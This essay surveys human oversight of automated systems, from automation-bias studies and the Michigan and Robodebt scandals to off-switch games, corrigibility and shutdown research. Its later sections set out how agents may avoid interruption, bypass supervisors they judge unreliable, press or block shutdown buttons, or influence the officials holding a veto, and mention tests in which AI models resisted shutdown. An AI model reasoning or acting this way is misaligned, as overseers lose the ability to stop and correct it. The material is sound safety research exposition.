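Supervisors can fail to check an automated system even when they have plenty of time. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used a computer system to accuse unemployed people of fraud, often without any official looking at the case, and most of those accusations were false. Nobody had to react within seconds, and an official could have found the problem on any working day by reading a few files.

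### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why people are bad at supervising automation. She was writing mainly about industrial plants. Designers, she observed, automate whatever they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which in practice means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over is the hardest part of the job, and people no longer do the easier work that kept them in practice for it.

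An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. The skill fades without use, so someone who has watched an automatic controller for years may perform like a beginner. Yet people take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. They also need to know what the process has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but a supervisor who has to act suddenly can't do that. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants depended on former manual operators, whose successors would never learn the work.

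People find it hard to keep watching a system that rarely fails. Laboratory studies have shown that even motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. People are also more likely to miss a fault when faults are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in simulated X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the bags contained one, and 30 per cent when only one bag in a hundred did.

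An alarm can monitor the system, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. A control loop can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a boiler is slowly losing power, the thermostat runs it for longer and the room stays at 20°C, until one cold night the boiler can't keep the room warm even by running constantly.

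Bainbridge's most serious objection is that if a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The supervisor can judge only whether they look acceptable. But the owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, so it is unclear why they should trust the supervisor's judgement over the computer's. Lem's advisers, who had the power to intervene, were in the same position.

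### Following wrong advice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. This bias leads people to miss problems the machine has not flagged and to act on incorrect advice.

A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for those who received advice without errors.

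The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment with 223 health professionals which suggests that bad advice is worse than none. Correct AI support made participants far more likely to decide correctly, but incorrect support made them much less accurate than they were unaided.

Experience only partly protects people from following wrong automated advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 per cent correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20 per cent right and the most experienced 46 per cent.

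The *International AI Safety Report* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI assistance. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work or if they already thought well of AI.

Some of this evidence probably exaggerates the problem. A 2025 review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, on tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own job. But the radiologists in Dratsch's study were doing a familiar task, and wrong advice still misled the best of them about half the time.

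### Doctors after the machine is switched off

Supervisors are a fallback only if they can still do the work themselves. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors at four Polish clinics kept that ability. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a bowel examination, and from then on they used it on some days but not others.

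The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before doctors began using the software with 648 from the three months after, all performed without its help. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

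The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the result. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, and the fall in detection remained. Workload was harder to adjust for. Poland had suspended its screening programme, the clinics took in more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Hurried doctors may look less carefully. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, a smaller share than before they had it. That difference could be chance, but it may be a sign that something besides lost skill lowered detection both with and without the software.

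A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of a similar program. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using the program and 27.2 per cent after. The odds ratio (1 means no change), not adjusted for differences between the patients, was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish study's odds ratio, 0.70, lies outside that range, although the two teams counted different growths.

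Both results may be right. The Norwegian program had not improved the experienced doctors' detection while it was on, so they may never have relied on it. The Polish doctors were still switching between days with and without the software, which may have affected their attention more than their skill. So far, the evidence that AI erodes medical skill within months comes mostly from one study with a weak design. Both studies offer little evidence about how a supervisor would perform after ten years away from the job.

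### Grid operators who ignore the machine

Over-reliance on automation is not yet the main problem in power grid control rooms. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic et al., 2024) describes American operators who still take most control actions themselves and coordinate them by talking to field crews and other control centres. Many once worked on power lines or ran naval reactors. They distrust new technology and expect a tool to be extremely consistent before they use it.

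In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022), Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues watched one operator work through seven simulated emergencies with and without advice from a neural network. He took longer with the advice in four of them, and often ignored it. In five emergencies, he rated his trust in the program at about 2 out of 5, roughly a point below his trust in the printed procedures. The program too readily proposed cutting off customers, which operators treat as a last resort, and it identified substations by number, while operators know them by name.

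One person testing an early prototype cannot show how operators in general behave. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes a more mature tool, GridOptions from the Dutch-German grid company TenneT, as among the first AI-based advisers in a working control room. It offers several plans for relieving overloaded lines, and the operators choose one and carry it out. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that GridOptions showed simple switching could reduce congestion by 10 to 20 per cent. Operators check a tool they distrust. If Bainbridge is right, they will check less as the advice improves, so a test of the bad prototype cannot show how they will behave once the advice is good.

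### Michigan's fraud detector

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The system compared claimants' reports with their employers' and sent a questionnaire to anyone whose records disagreed. According to allegations that a federal appeals court summarised in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), people had ten days to answer, and the system treated a failure to answer as fraud. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts their owners no longer checked. The system also spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, so someone who had worked for six weeks and then claimed benefits appeared to have worked the whole quarter.

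The agency demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, plus interest, and took money from wages and tax refunds. When it later reviewed its decisions, it found that 85 per cent of 40,195 fully automated fraud findings were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589 findings, yet 44 per cent of those were also wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so comparing them doesn't show how many errors the staff prevented.

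Warnings came from outside the agency. In spring 2015 the United Auto Workers union and several claimants sued, and Steve Gray, who ran a legal clinic for unemployed workers at the University of Michigan, complained to the federal Department of Labor. The agency stopped issuing fully automated findings that August, and a 2017 settlement required it to review the old ones. It refunded about $21 million. In 2022 Michigan's supreme court ruled that claimants could also seek damages, and the state settled for another $20 million.

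The agency had little financial reason to look for errors sooner. The fund that received the penalties grew from about $3 million in 2011 to more than $150 million in 2016.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used much the same arithmetic. It took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year, and compared the result with what the person had reported while receiving benefits. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Her average income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she seems to have hidden that amount each fortnight she was unemployed. People in this position had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years before.

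Before the scheme was automated, staff investigated about 20,000 such mismatches a year, often by asking employers. At its peak, the automated scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week. According to the department's own figures in early 2017, about one in five people who received a first letter owed nothing. There is no overall error rate, because averaging alone could not legally establish a debt, even when the amount happened to be correct.

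The scheme ran from 2015 to November 2019, and people warned the government throughout. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that government lawyers had advised in December 2014 that the law did not allow debts calculated in this way. Colleen Taylor, who checked debts for the department, wrote to its head in 2017 about mistakes she was seeing. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled that averaging did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal or change the scheme. In 2018 a law firm sent a draft opinion that the method was probably unlawful, but officials never asked for the final version.

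The scheme ended because Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and in November 2019 the government conceded that the debt was unlawful. In 2021 the judge who approved a class settlement found that the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government repaid the money and paid A$112 million in compensation. The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

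Automation bias explains little of this. Staff, lawyers and a tribunal all saw the error, but the managers above them had promised budget savings of more than a billion dollars. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that debates about oversight focus too much on the official who uses a system and too little on whether the person affected can question the decision. Claimants in both countries knew which weeks they had worked, but both schemes put the burden of proof on them and made it hard to meet.

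### Article 14 and Green's objection

The European Union addresses this problem in Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, "remain aware" of automation bias, and override or stop the system. For systems that identify people at a distance by face or other biometric data, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers training, authority and support.

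From December 2027 these rules will cover decisions on public benefits, but they might not cover another system like Robodebt. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and Robodebt used such a rule when it divided a person's annual income by 26.

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks that requirements of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world and compared what they require of people with the experimental evidence. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require, since they follow bad advice, reject good advice and do not reliably notice errors. Yet the policies let an agency adopt a flawed system and claim that it is safe because a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong,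 a clerk who could not have prevented it is blamed instead of the officials who bought the system.

The evidence supports much of this. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and wrong advice still misled them, so telling people to stay aware of automation bias will probably achieve little. Nearly half of Michigan's findings were wrong even when staff took part. But Green does not propose to remove people. He wants an agency to present evidence beforehand that the system suits the task and that its staff can oversee it, and then to submit its case for public approval. He would accept a rule like Article 14 where someone had tested the oversight and found that it worked.

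### Supervision that works better

Human oversight of automation works in some settings, or can be made to work. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impractical. A simple simulator is enough to teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast reactions. Since nobody can rehearse an unknown fault, training should teach general strategies. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice from real faults.

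Practice has to cover thinking as well as manual control. Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014) and gradually took away the automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the aircraft fairly well. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and deciding what came next, tasks the computers normally did for them.

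*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a breast imaging simulation in which the odds of automation bias were about a tenth as high for trainees at the higher of two levels as for those at the lower. The simulation included only 20 trainees, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but its direction agrees with Dratsch's results.

Interfaces can also be designed to make people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested such designs, called cognitive forcing functions, which include having users decide for themselves before they see the advice. In an experiment with 199 people, these reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the advice did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so an employer that buys software its staff enjoy using may well choose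 a less effective design. Explanations alone are a poor remedy, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that they sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

It is easier to reduce the effort that correction takes. A program that named substations would have spared the grid operator a step each time he checked its advice. Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and to decide by methods and at a speed that a person could follow, even if this made them less efficient. She warned against faking computer failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the computer.

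How work is divided between people and software also matters. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes oversight in air traffic control as part of the ordinary job, since controllers accept or reject the software's suggestions all day. This keeps them in practice, unlike someone who only watches. The paper still predicts that oversight will fail if controllers have too much to do, or if it is unclear whether they or their supervisor should step in.

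None of this would have been much use in Michigan, where many cases went through without anyone looking at them. A public body that makes thousands of decisions can instead have staff investigate a random sample from scratch, without seeing the machine's conclusion. This avoids Bainbridge's impossible task, because the staff can take days over each case instead of having to keep up with the computer. At Michigan's error rate of 85 per cent, a sample of ten automated findings would have had a more than 99 per cent chance of containing at least five false accusations. The results would have to go to someone outside the agency who could act on them. Carney's rulings gave Australian officials much the same information, but the tribunal did not publish decisions at his level, and the letters continued for more than two years.

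## How an optimising regulator responds to being overridden

A supervisor who notices an error and acts in time may still fail, because the regulator can cancel the action. The regulator needs no malice to do this, and often no intelligence, because it treats an override that moves the regulated quantity away from its target as another disturbance to correct.

### Overriding a simple controller

Suppose a bakery's software keeps 100 tonnes of flour in a warehouse. The bakers use 20 tonnes a day, and every evening the software orders enough to bring the stock back to 100 tonnes the next morning. One evening a manager who wants to cut spending cancels the order. By the following evening the stock is down to 60 tonnes, so the software orders 40. The manager has delayed the purchase by a day and saved nothing.

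If the manager lowers the target to 80 tonnes instead, the software makes the saving itself. The manager could also cap orders at 10 tonnes a day, but this works only if the software can't raise the stock any other way. If it can transfer flour from other warehouses, it will, much as Lem's box got round a ban.

Some controllers also react after an override ends. For example, a heating controller may keep a running total of past errors. If a technician turns off the boiler for two hours to repair it, the total keeps growing, and the controller then overheats the room until the total comes down again. Engineers call this integral windup. They can prevent it by freezing the total during the repair, so that the controller resumes with the total it had before.

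### Controllers that learn from interruptions

A controller that learns can change its behaviour so that people override it less often. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it receives nothing. Ignoring walking time, outdoor work therefore yields 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside. It can learn this without any concept of a person or a switch. Its owners intervened to keep it dry and did not intend to reduce the outdoor work.

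Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour and to keep that change out of what it learns. Whether this works depends on the learning rule. Two standard rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep a table that scores each action in each situation, and revise each score using the reward just received and the value of the situation that follows. Q-learning values that situation by the best action available in it, while Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes next. When a person forces the robot to stop outside, Sarsa therefore lowers the score for going out, while Q-learning still scores going out as though the robot would carry a box.

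Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if repeated interruptions do not stop its choices from approaching those that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and that ordinary Sarsa does not. Sarsa gains the property with a small change. During an interruption, it updates its scores with an action it would have chosen itself instead of the one the person forced on it. This resembles freezing the heating controller's total.

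The proofs require the robot to keep exploring, so the stop button cannot work every time. It may fail often at first but must fail less and less over time. In the proof for an ideal learner that can cope with any computable, deterministic environment, about 7 per cent of attempts to stop the learner would still fail after a million steps, which is too many for a power station to rely on the button.

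A safely interruptible learner acts as if no further interruption will come, so it does not prepare for one. If a water company stops its pumps every night for maintenance, the controller should fill the tanks beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong say that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

Developers can avoid some of these problems by choosing a suitable algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that some common algorithms do not take overrides into account, while others learn, to varying degrees, to avoid overrides that reduce their reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) says that policy-gradient methods, which developers now often use to train language models, are not safely interruptible without modification.

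### The off-switch game

A machine that plans with a world model can include its supervisor in the model. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when such a machine would leave its off switch alone. In their game, the machine's only objective is to bring about what a person values, but it does not know how much the person values a certain action. It has three options:

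- It can act at once, bypassing the switch. The person then gets the value of the action, whatever that is.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person, who knows the value, either allows the action or switches the machine off.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the person blocks the action whenever it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a person who always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action might be either good or bad.

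Now suppose the person judges wrongly with probability *p*, blocking good actions and allowing bad ones equally often. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *p*) − 0.2 × 20 × *p* = 8 − 12*p*

Waiting is worth more than acting at once, which is worth 4, only if the supervisor's error rate *p* is below one third. Waiting is worth 6.8 if the supervisor errs 10 per cent of the time but only 2 if the supervisor errs half the time, in which case the machine does better by acting at once. Such a machine therefore has a reason not to wait for a supervisor who cannot judge well, perhaps for lack of time or information.

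The better the machine's proposals are, the more accurate the supervisor has to be for waiting to be worthwhile. If only 5 per cent of the machine's actions are harmful, acting at once is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5*p*. Waiting is then better only if *p*, the supervisor's error rate, is below about 9.5 per cent. The game also assumes that waiting loses nothing. If delay reduced the payoff by 3 in the original example, the supervisor could err at most one time in twelve.

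Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model of human error, in which people go wrong mainly when little is at stake. If the machine's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(*C*)

Here π is the probability that the person allows the action, and E[π′] measures how steeply that probability rises with the action's value. Pr(*C*) is the chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess. More uncertainty (a larger σ) makes waiting more attractive, as long as the person tends to allow better actions more often. But making the machine as uncertain as possible would leave it of little use.

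Sometimes the machine should not wait for a human decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But the decision whether to wait depends on the machine's own estimate of *p*, so a machine that underestimates its supervisors would bypass good ones too.

### Private information and wrong beliefs

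The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows, which would rarely be true when a machine regulates an economy. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and find that a machine may bypass even a person who reasons perfectly.

In their example, a machine has code for deleting a person's files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the machine knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

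| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always waits, the person's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The pair can raise the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the machine runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person more information, or the machine less, can make the machine wait less often. If the machine knows everything the person knows, it never has a reason to wait.

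Uncertainty about human preferences does not guarantee deference either. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that the machine might not value learning, or might not be certain that it would learn what people prefer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is imperfectly rational, the machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about their preferences, though *The Off-Switch Game* had already shown that this uncertainty is not sufficient.

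The main objection, made in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), is that the argument fails if the machine's beliefs are wrong, which is when people most need the switch. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general theory behind the game. In one of Carey's examples, an action is worth 2 to half of people and −50 to the other half. In a tenth of machines, a programmer has put a plus sign instead of a minus, so the machine values the action at 54 instead of −50.

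Such a machine assigns an expected value of at least 2 to continuing and 0 to stopping, whichever kind of person it is paired with. An order to stop cannot change this, because the error is in how the machine converts information into value. The faulty machine is paired with the second kind of person 5 per cent of the time, which lowers the person's average payoff by 2.5. All the other cases together can raise it by at most 1.9, so the person loses on average whatever the orders.

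The person can guard against a faulty machine if programmers hard-code it to obey a stop command. He first orders a safe alternative worth 1, which a working machine carries out, and stops any machine that disobeys. This strategy is worth 0.9 on average, but it fails if a faulty machine can reach its goal by a route on which the stop command does not work. Carey wants a machine's obedience to depend on one small, verified module instead of on all its beliefs being correct.

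### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, had already looked for a goal that would make a machine accept correction even if its designers had made mistakes. They call a machine corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it. For the simple case of a shutdown button, they require that the machine's goal give it reason to:

1. shut down when someone presses the button;
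2. leave people free to press it;
3. avoid pressing the button or causing anyone to press it;
4. build other machines only if they obey shutdown commands too;
5. otherwise do its normal job.

Rewarding a machine for shutting down can give it a reason to interfere with people's decision to shut it down if the reward is the wrong size. Suppose the machine expects a reward of 100 for carrying on. If it would get 50 for shutting down, it benefits from keeping people away from the shutdown button. If it would get 150, it benefits from getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. Soares and colleagues prove that a reward can be too low or too high in this way whenever the machine has a suitable means of influencing the people in charge.

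A more careful method, called utility indifference, adjusts the reward so that the machine's expected value is the same whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues prove that such a machine shuts down on command and will not give up anything merely to change the chance of a press. The method fails in other ways, however. A machine that writes software for heavy machinery, for example, will not accept even a slight inconvenience to make that machinery obey the button, because the adjusted reward fully compensates it for a shutdown anyway.

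The machine may also press its own button. Suppose a coin toss will bring it 10 for heads and nothing for tails, an average of 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The machine's formula then gives a value of 10 whichever way the coin lands, so the machine builds the arm. Soares and colleagues concluded in 2015 that nobody had found a goal that met all five requirements.

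### Attempts to make obedience come first

More recent proposals give up a single score that trades obedience against useful work. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no single reward can meet all five requirements in every environment of a class where the machine can tamper with its own reward and some disasters earn it a positive score. He instead ranks five objectives: waiting for the person, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the job. He proves that this ranking works in a version of the off-switch game. He also extends the guarantee to longer tasks and to machines that copy themselves, with a limit on how often small errors in learning the objectives can lead to a violation.

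*The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a related proof by Alessio Benavoli and colleagues that an ordinary scale of value cannot express the rule that a machine must never disobey a stop command. The penalty for disobeying would have to be infinitely larger than any reward, so the designer has to rank obeying the command above everything else. The paper adds that, in practice, the surrounding infrastructure must also be able to reach a safe state after the stop.

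A ranking makes the machine obey bad supervisors as well as good ones. With the coin-tossing supervisor, an obedient machine would get an average of 2 when it could have had 4. Nayebi proves that corrigibility does not guarantee a good result, so he has to assume separately that the person presses the switch whenever stopping would be better. His machine also waits for permission every time in the one-round game, which a regulator that has to act within seconds cannot do. He proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary hacked machine will ever become disobedient, although checks over a limited period are feasible.

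In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Elliott Thornley proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown, even when they must give something up to do so. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he proposes training agents to prefer one outcome to another only if they would run for equally long in both. Such agents would have no reason to give something up to run for longer.

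Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks this would make machines less useful, since some good results take longer. In simulations by other researchers, agents trained this way collected coins in a small grid and could press a button to get more time. They were trained to choose the shorter and the longer game equally often, however many extra coins the longer one offered. Thorstad also argues that Thornley's theorem leaves out the fact that a request to stop is evidence that continuing could be harmful. A machine that gave weight to human preferences might then comply. The off-switch game relies on the same reasoning, so Carey's objection applies here too.

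A regulator with a benevolent goal might still work to prevent overrides. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no value in correction. If that goal is human welfare, the agent has no reason to destroy humanity, but it may gain by influencing the few people who can overrule it. If a dozen officials hold a veto in a country of 50 million, harming them would hardly affect total welfare. The officials could formally keep their veto but never have occasion to use it. Clark's argument does not show how strong this incentive would be, and it is disputed whether real systems treat their goals as settled.

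### Idealised agents and deployed software

According to Thorstad, tests have found that some leading current AI models resist shutdown in some situations, though clear instructions to comply greatly reduce this in most of them. Neither these tests nor the theorems about planning agents are evidence that the software now running power grids, water networks or payment systems resists its operators.

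Soares and colleagues say that it is easy to make a simple agent stop when a button is pressed. This becomes difficult when an agent can consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, manipulating its programmers or building machines without buttons. An ordinary turbine governor can only let in more or less steam or water, and neither affects its off switch. The faulty program at Knight Capital kept trading because staff did not disconnect it, but it did nothing to stop them from doing so.

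Any controller with a fixed target may undo an override, as the flour software does. Overrides can also mislead a program that learns from its own records. Suppose a shop's pricing program proposes to raise a price from €2 to €3, and the manager keeps it at €2. If the records pair the proposed €3 with sales made at €2, the program will learn that raising the price to €3 does not reduce sales, and it will propose more increases. The shop can avoid this by recording the price customers paid and marking the override.

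Operators can test whether the program counteracts overrides by overriding a single decision in a safe period and watching whether its next few decisions bring the quantity back to where it was. To find out whether it has learned from overrides, they can compare its proposals before and after several months in which people often overruled it.

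## How dependence makes a system too costly to switch off

An off switch can work perfectly, on a machine that does not resist being switched off, and still be unusable because people depend on the machine too heavily. Organisations seldom plan to become this dependent. They usually do so through a series of savings that each look sensible at the time.

### How savings remove the fallback

Suppose a wholesaler supplies food to all the supermarkets in a region, and 40 planners decide each day which lorry takes what to which shop. The firm buys software that does this better. At first the planners stay and check the routes, and if the software fails they take over the next morning. After a good year the firm keeps ten of them. After a second good year it lets those ten go and cancels the old planning program, which nobody has opened for months. Deliveries are now so punctual that the supermarkets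 cut their stocks from five days' worth to two and turn their storerooms into shop floor.

The switch still works, but pressing it would now empty the shelves within two days, and the firm would have to hire and train new planners before the lorries ran properly again. The accounts show unchanged software costs and a lower wage bill, but the expense of stopping would appear only once the firm switched the system off. McCoy's opinion article *Blaming AI for Outages Overlooks the People Who Restore Service* describes the same imbalance in office work: cutting a post saves money at once, but the employer may notice the loss of that employee's judgement only when the figures fail to add up.

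Restoring the old method also takes longer if other firms have abandoned it too, often because competition pushed them to make the same savings. A wholesaler can rehire planners within weeks if the rest of the industry still employs them, but if nobody does, it has to train new ones. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, warns that training and career pipelines could collapse if governments and employers assume that permanent automation is imminent. That damage would be done even if the automation proved disappointing.

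The United States gave up a fallback of this kind in 2010, when the Coast Guard shut down Loran-C, a network of ground-based radio beacons for navigation. Satellite navigation (GPS) had replaced it for nearly all users, and the government expected to save $36 million in the first year. Phone networks and power grids also use GPS signals to synchronize their clocks. In 2019 the research institute RTI International estimated that losing GPS would cost the American economy about $1 billion a day. At that rate, $36 million is the cost of about 52 minutes without GPS. This comparison overstates the value of Loran-C, which was much less accurate than GPS and could have replaced it for only some users. An adequate fallback would have needed new transmitters and receivers and would have cost more.

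### When stopping is worth the cost

A simple model shows how a longer restoration time changes the decision. Let *H* be the expected harm from leaving the system running, *c* the cost of each day without it, and *d* the number of days people need to restore a fallback. Stopping is worthwhile only if

*H* > *c* × *d*

Suppose an auditor finds a fault in the wholesaler's software that has a 2 per cent chance of causing €1 billion of harm, perhaps by sending out spoiled food. The expected harm is then €20 million. Each day without deliveries costs the region €4 million. Ten experienced planners could restore basic service in 2 days, but a firm with no planners would need 30 days.

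| | Ten planners kept | No planners kept |
|---|---|---|
| Days to restore deliveries | 2 | 30 |
| Cost of stopping | €8 million | €120 million |
| Expected harm from continuing | €20 million | €20 million |
| Cheaper choice | Stop | Continue |
| Chance of disaster above which stopping pays | 0.8 per cent | 12 per cent |

Both firms have the same faulty software. The firm with planners should switch it off as soon as it thinks the chance of disaster is above 0.8 per cent, while the firm without them should wait until it is above 12 per cent. A dependent organisation therefore needs much stronger evidence before it acts, and by the time it has that evidence, the spoiled food may already be in the shops.

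The harm from a real outage is less regular than this. The first day does little harm because the shops still have stock, but the tenth does a great deal. A crisis can also increase both the harm from switching the system off and the harm from leaving it on. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that AI systems in critical infrastructure handle uncertainty that statistics can represent, but struggle with cascading failures that go beyond their training assumptions. If this is right, the wholesaler's software is most likely to go wrong during something like a flood, when the region can least do without deliveries.

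The model also leaves out a third choice, which is to keep the software running until the firm has rebuilt its planning team. If the €20 million of expected harm is spread evenly over a year, running the software for another 30 days adds only about €1.6 million of harm. Even with the cost of hiring, that is far cheaper than an immediate stop. A dependent organisation can therefore still escape a harm that builds slowly, provided someone starts rebuilding the team. That is difficult in practice, because managers who dismissed the planners to save money would have to start paying for them again before anything had gone wrong.

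Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a society can hand decisions to machines without permanently disempowering its people, who may keep the right to decide and other ways of getting the work done. People would be permanently disempowered only if those alternatives disappeared, which could happen as dependence builds up, without any single decisive incident.

### AI in American infrastructure

On 3 December 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, published a paper on how far infrastructure has moved in this direction. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) conclude that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks, and that companies are adopting it faster than anyone is making it safe to rely on. They expect AI to gradually replace human workers, which would leave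 people with fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or reverse course.

Infrastructure and AI can come to depend on each other, since data centres need electricity, water and telecommunications. This could make recovery difficult. If operators needed AI to restart a grid after a long blackout, someone would first have to supply power to the data centres that ran it.

Pendleton and colleagues take their main historical evidence from the internet. Utilities gradually began connecting their systems to it in the 1990s and have struggled with many cyber threats ever since. Pendleton and colleagues see the same pattern with AI, but with more at stake. A model failure at a bank may cause an unnecessary fraud alert, while the failure of an AI-based control system at a utility may cut off power or water. In a January 2024 paper, they warned about the concentration of information and systems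 in a handful of cloud companies, and they regard several large cloud outages since then as confirmation.

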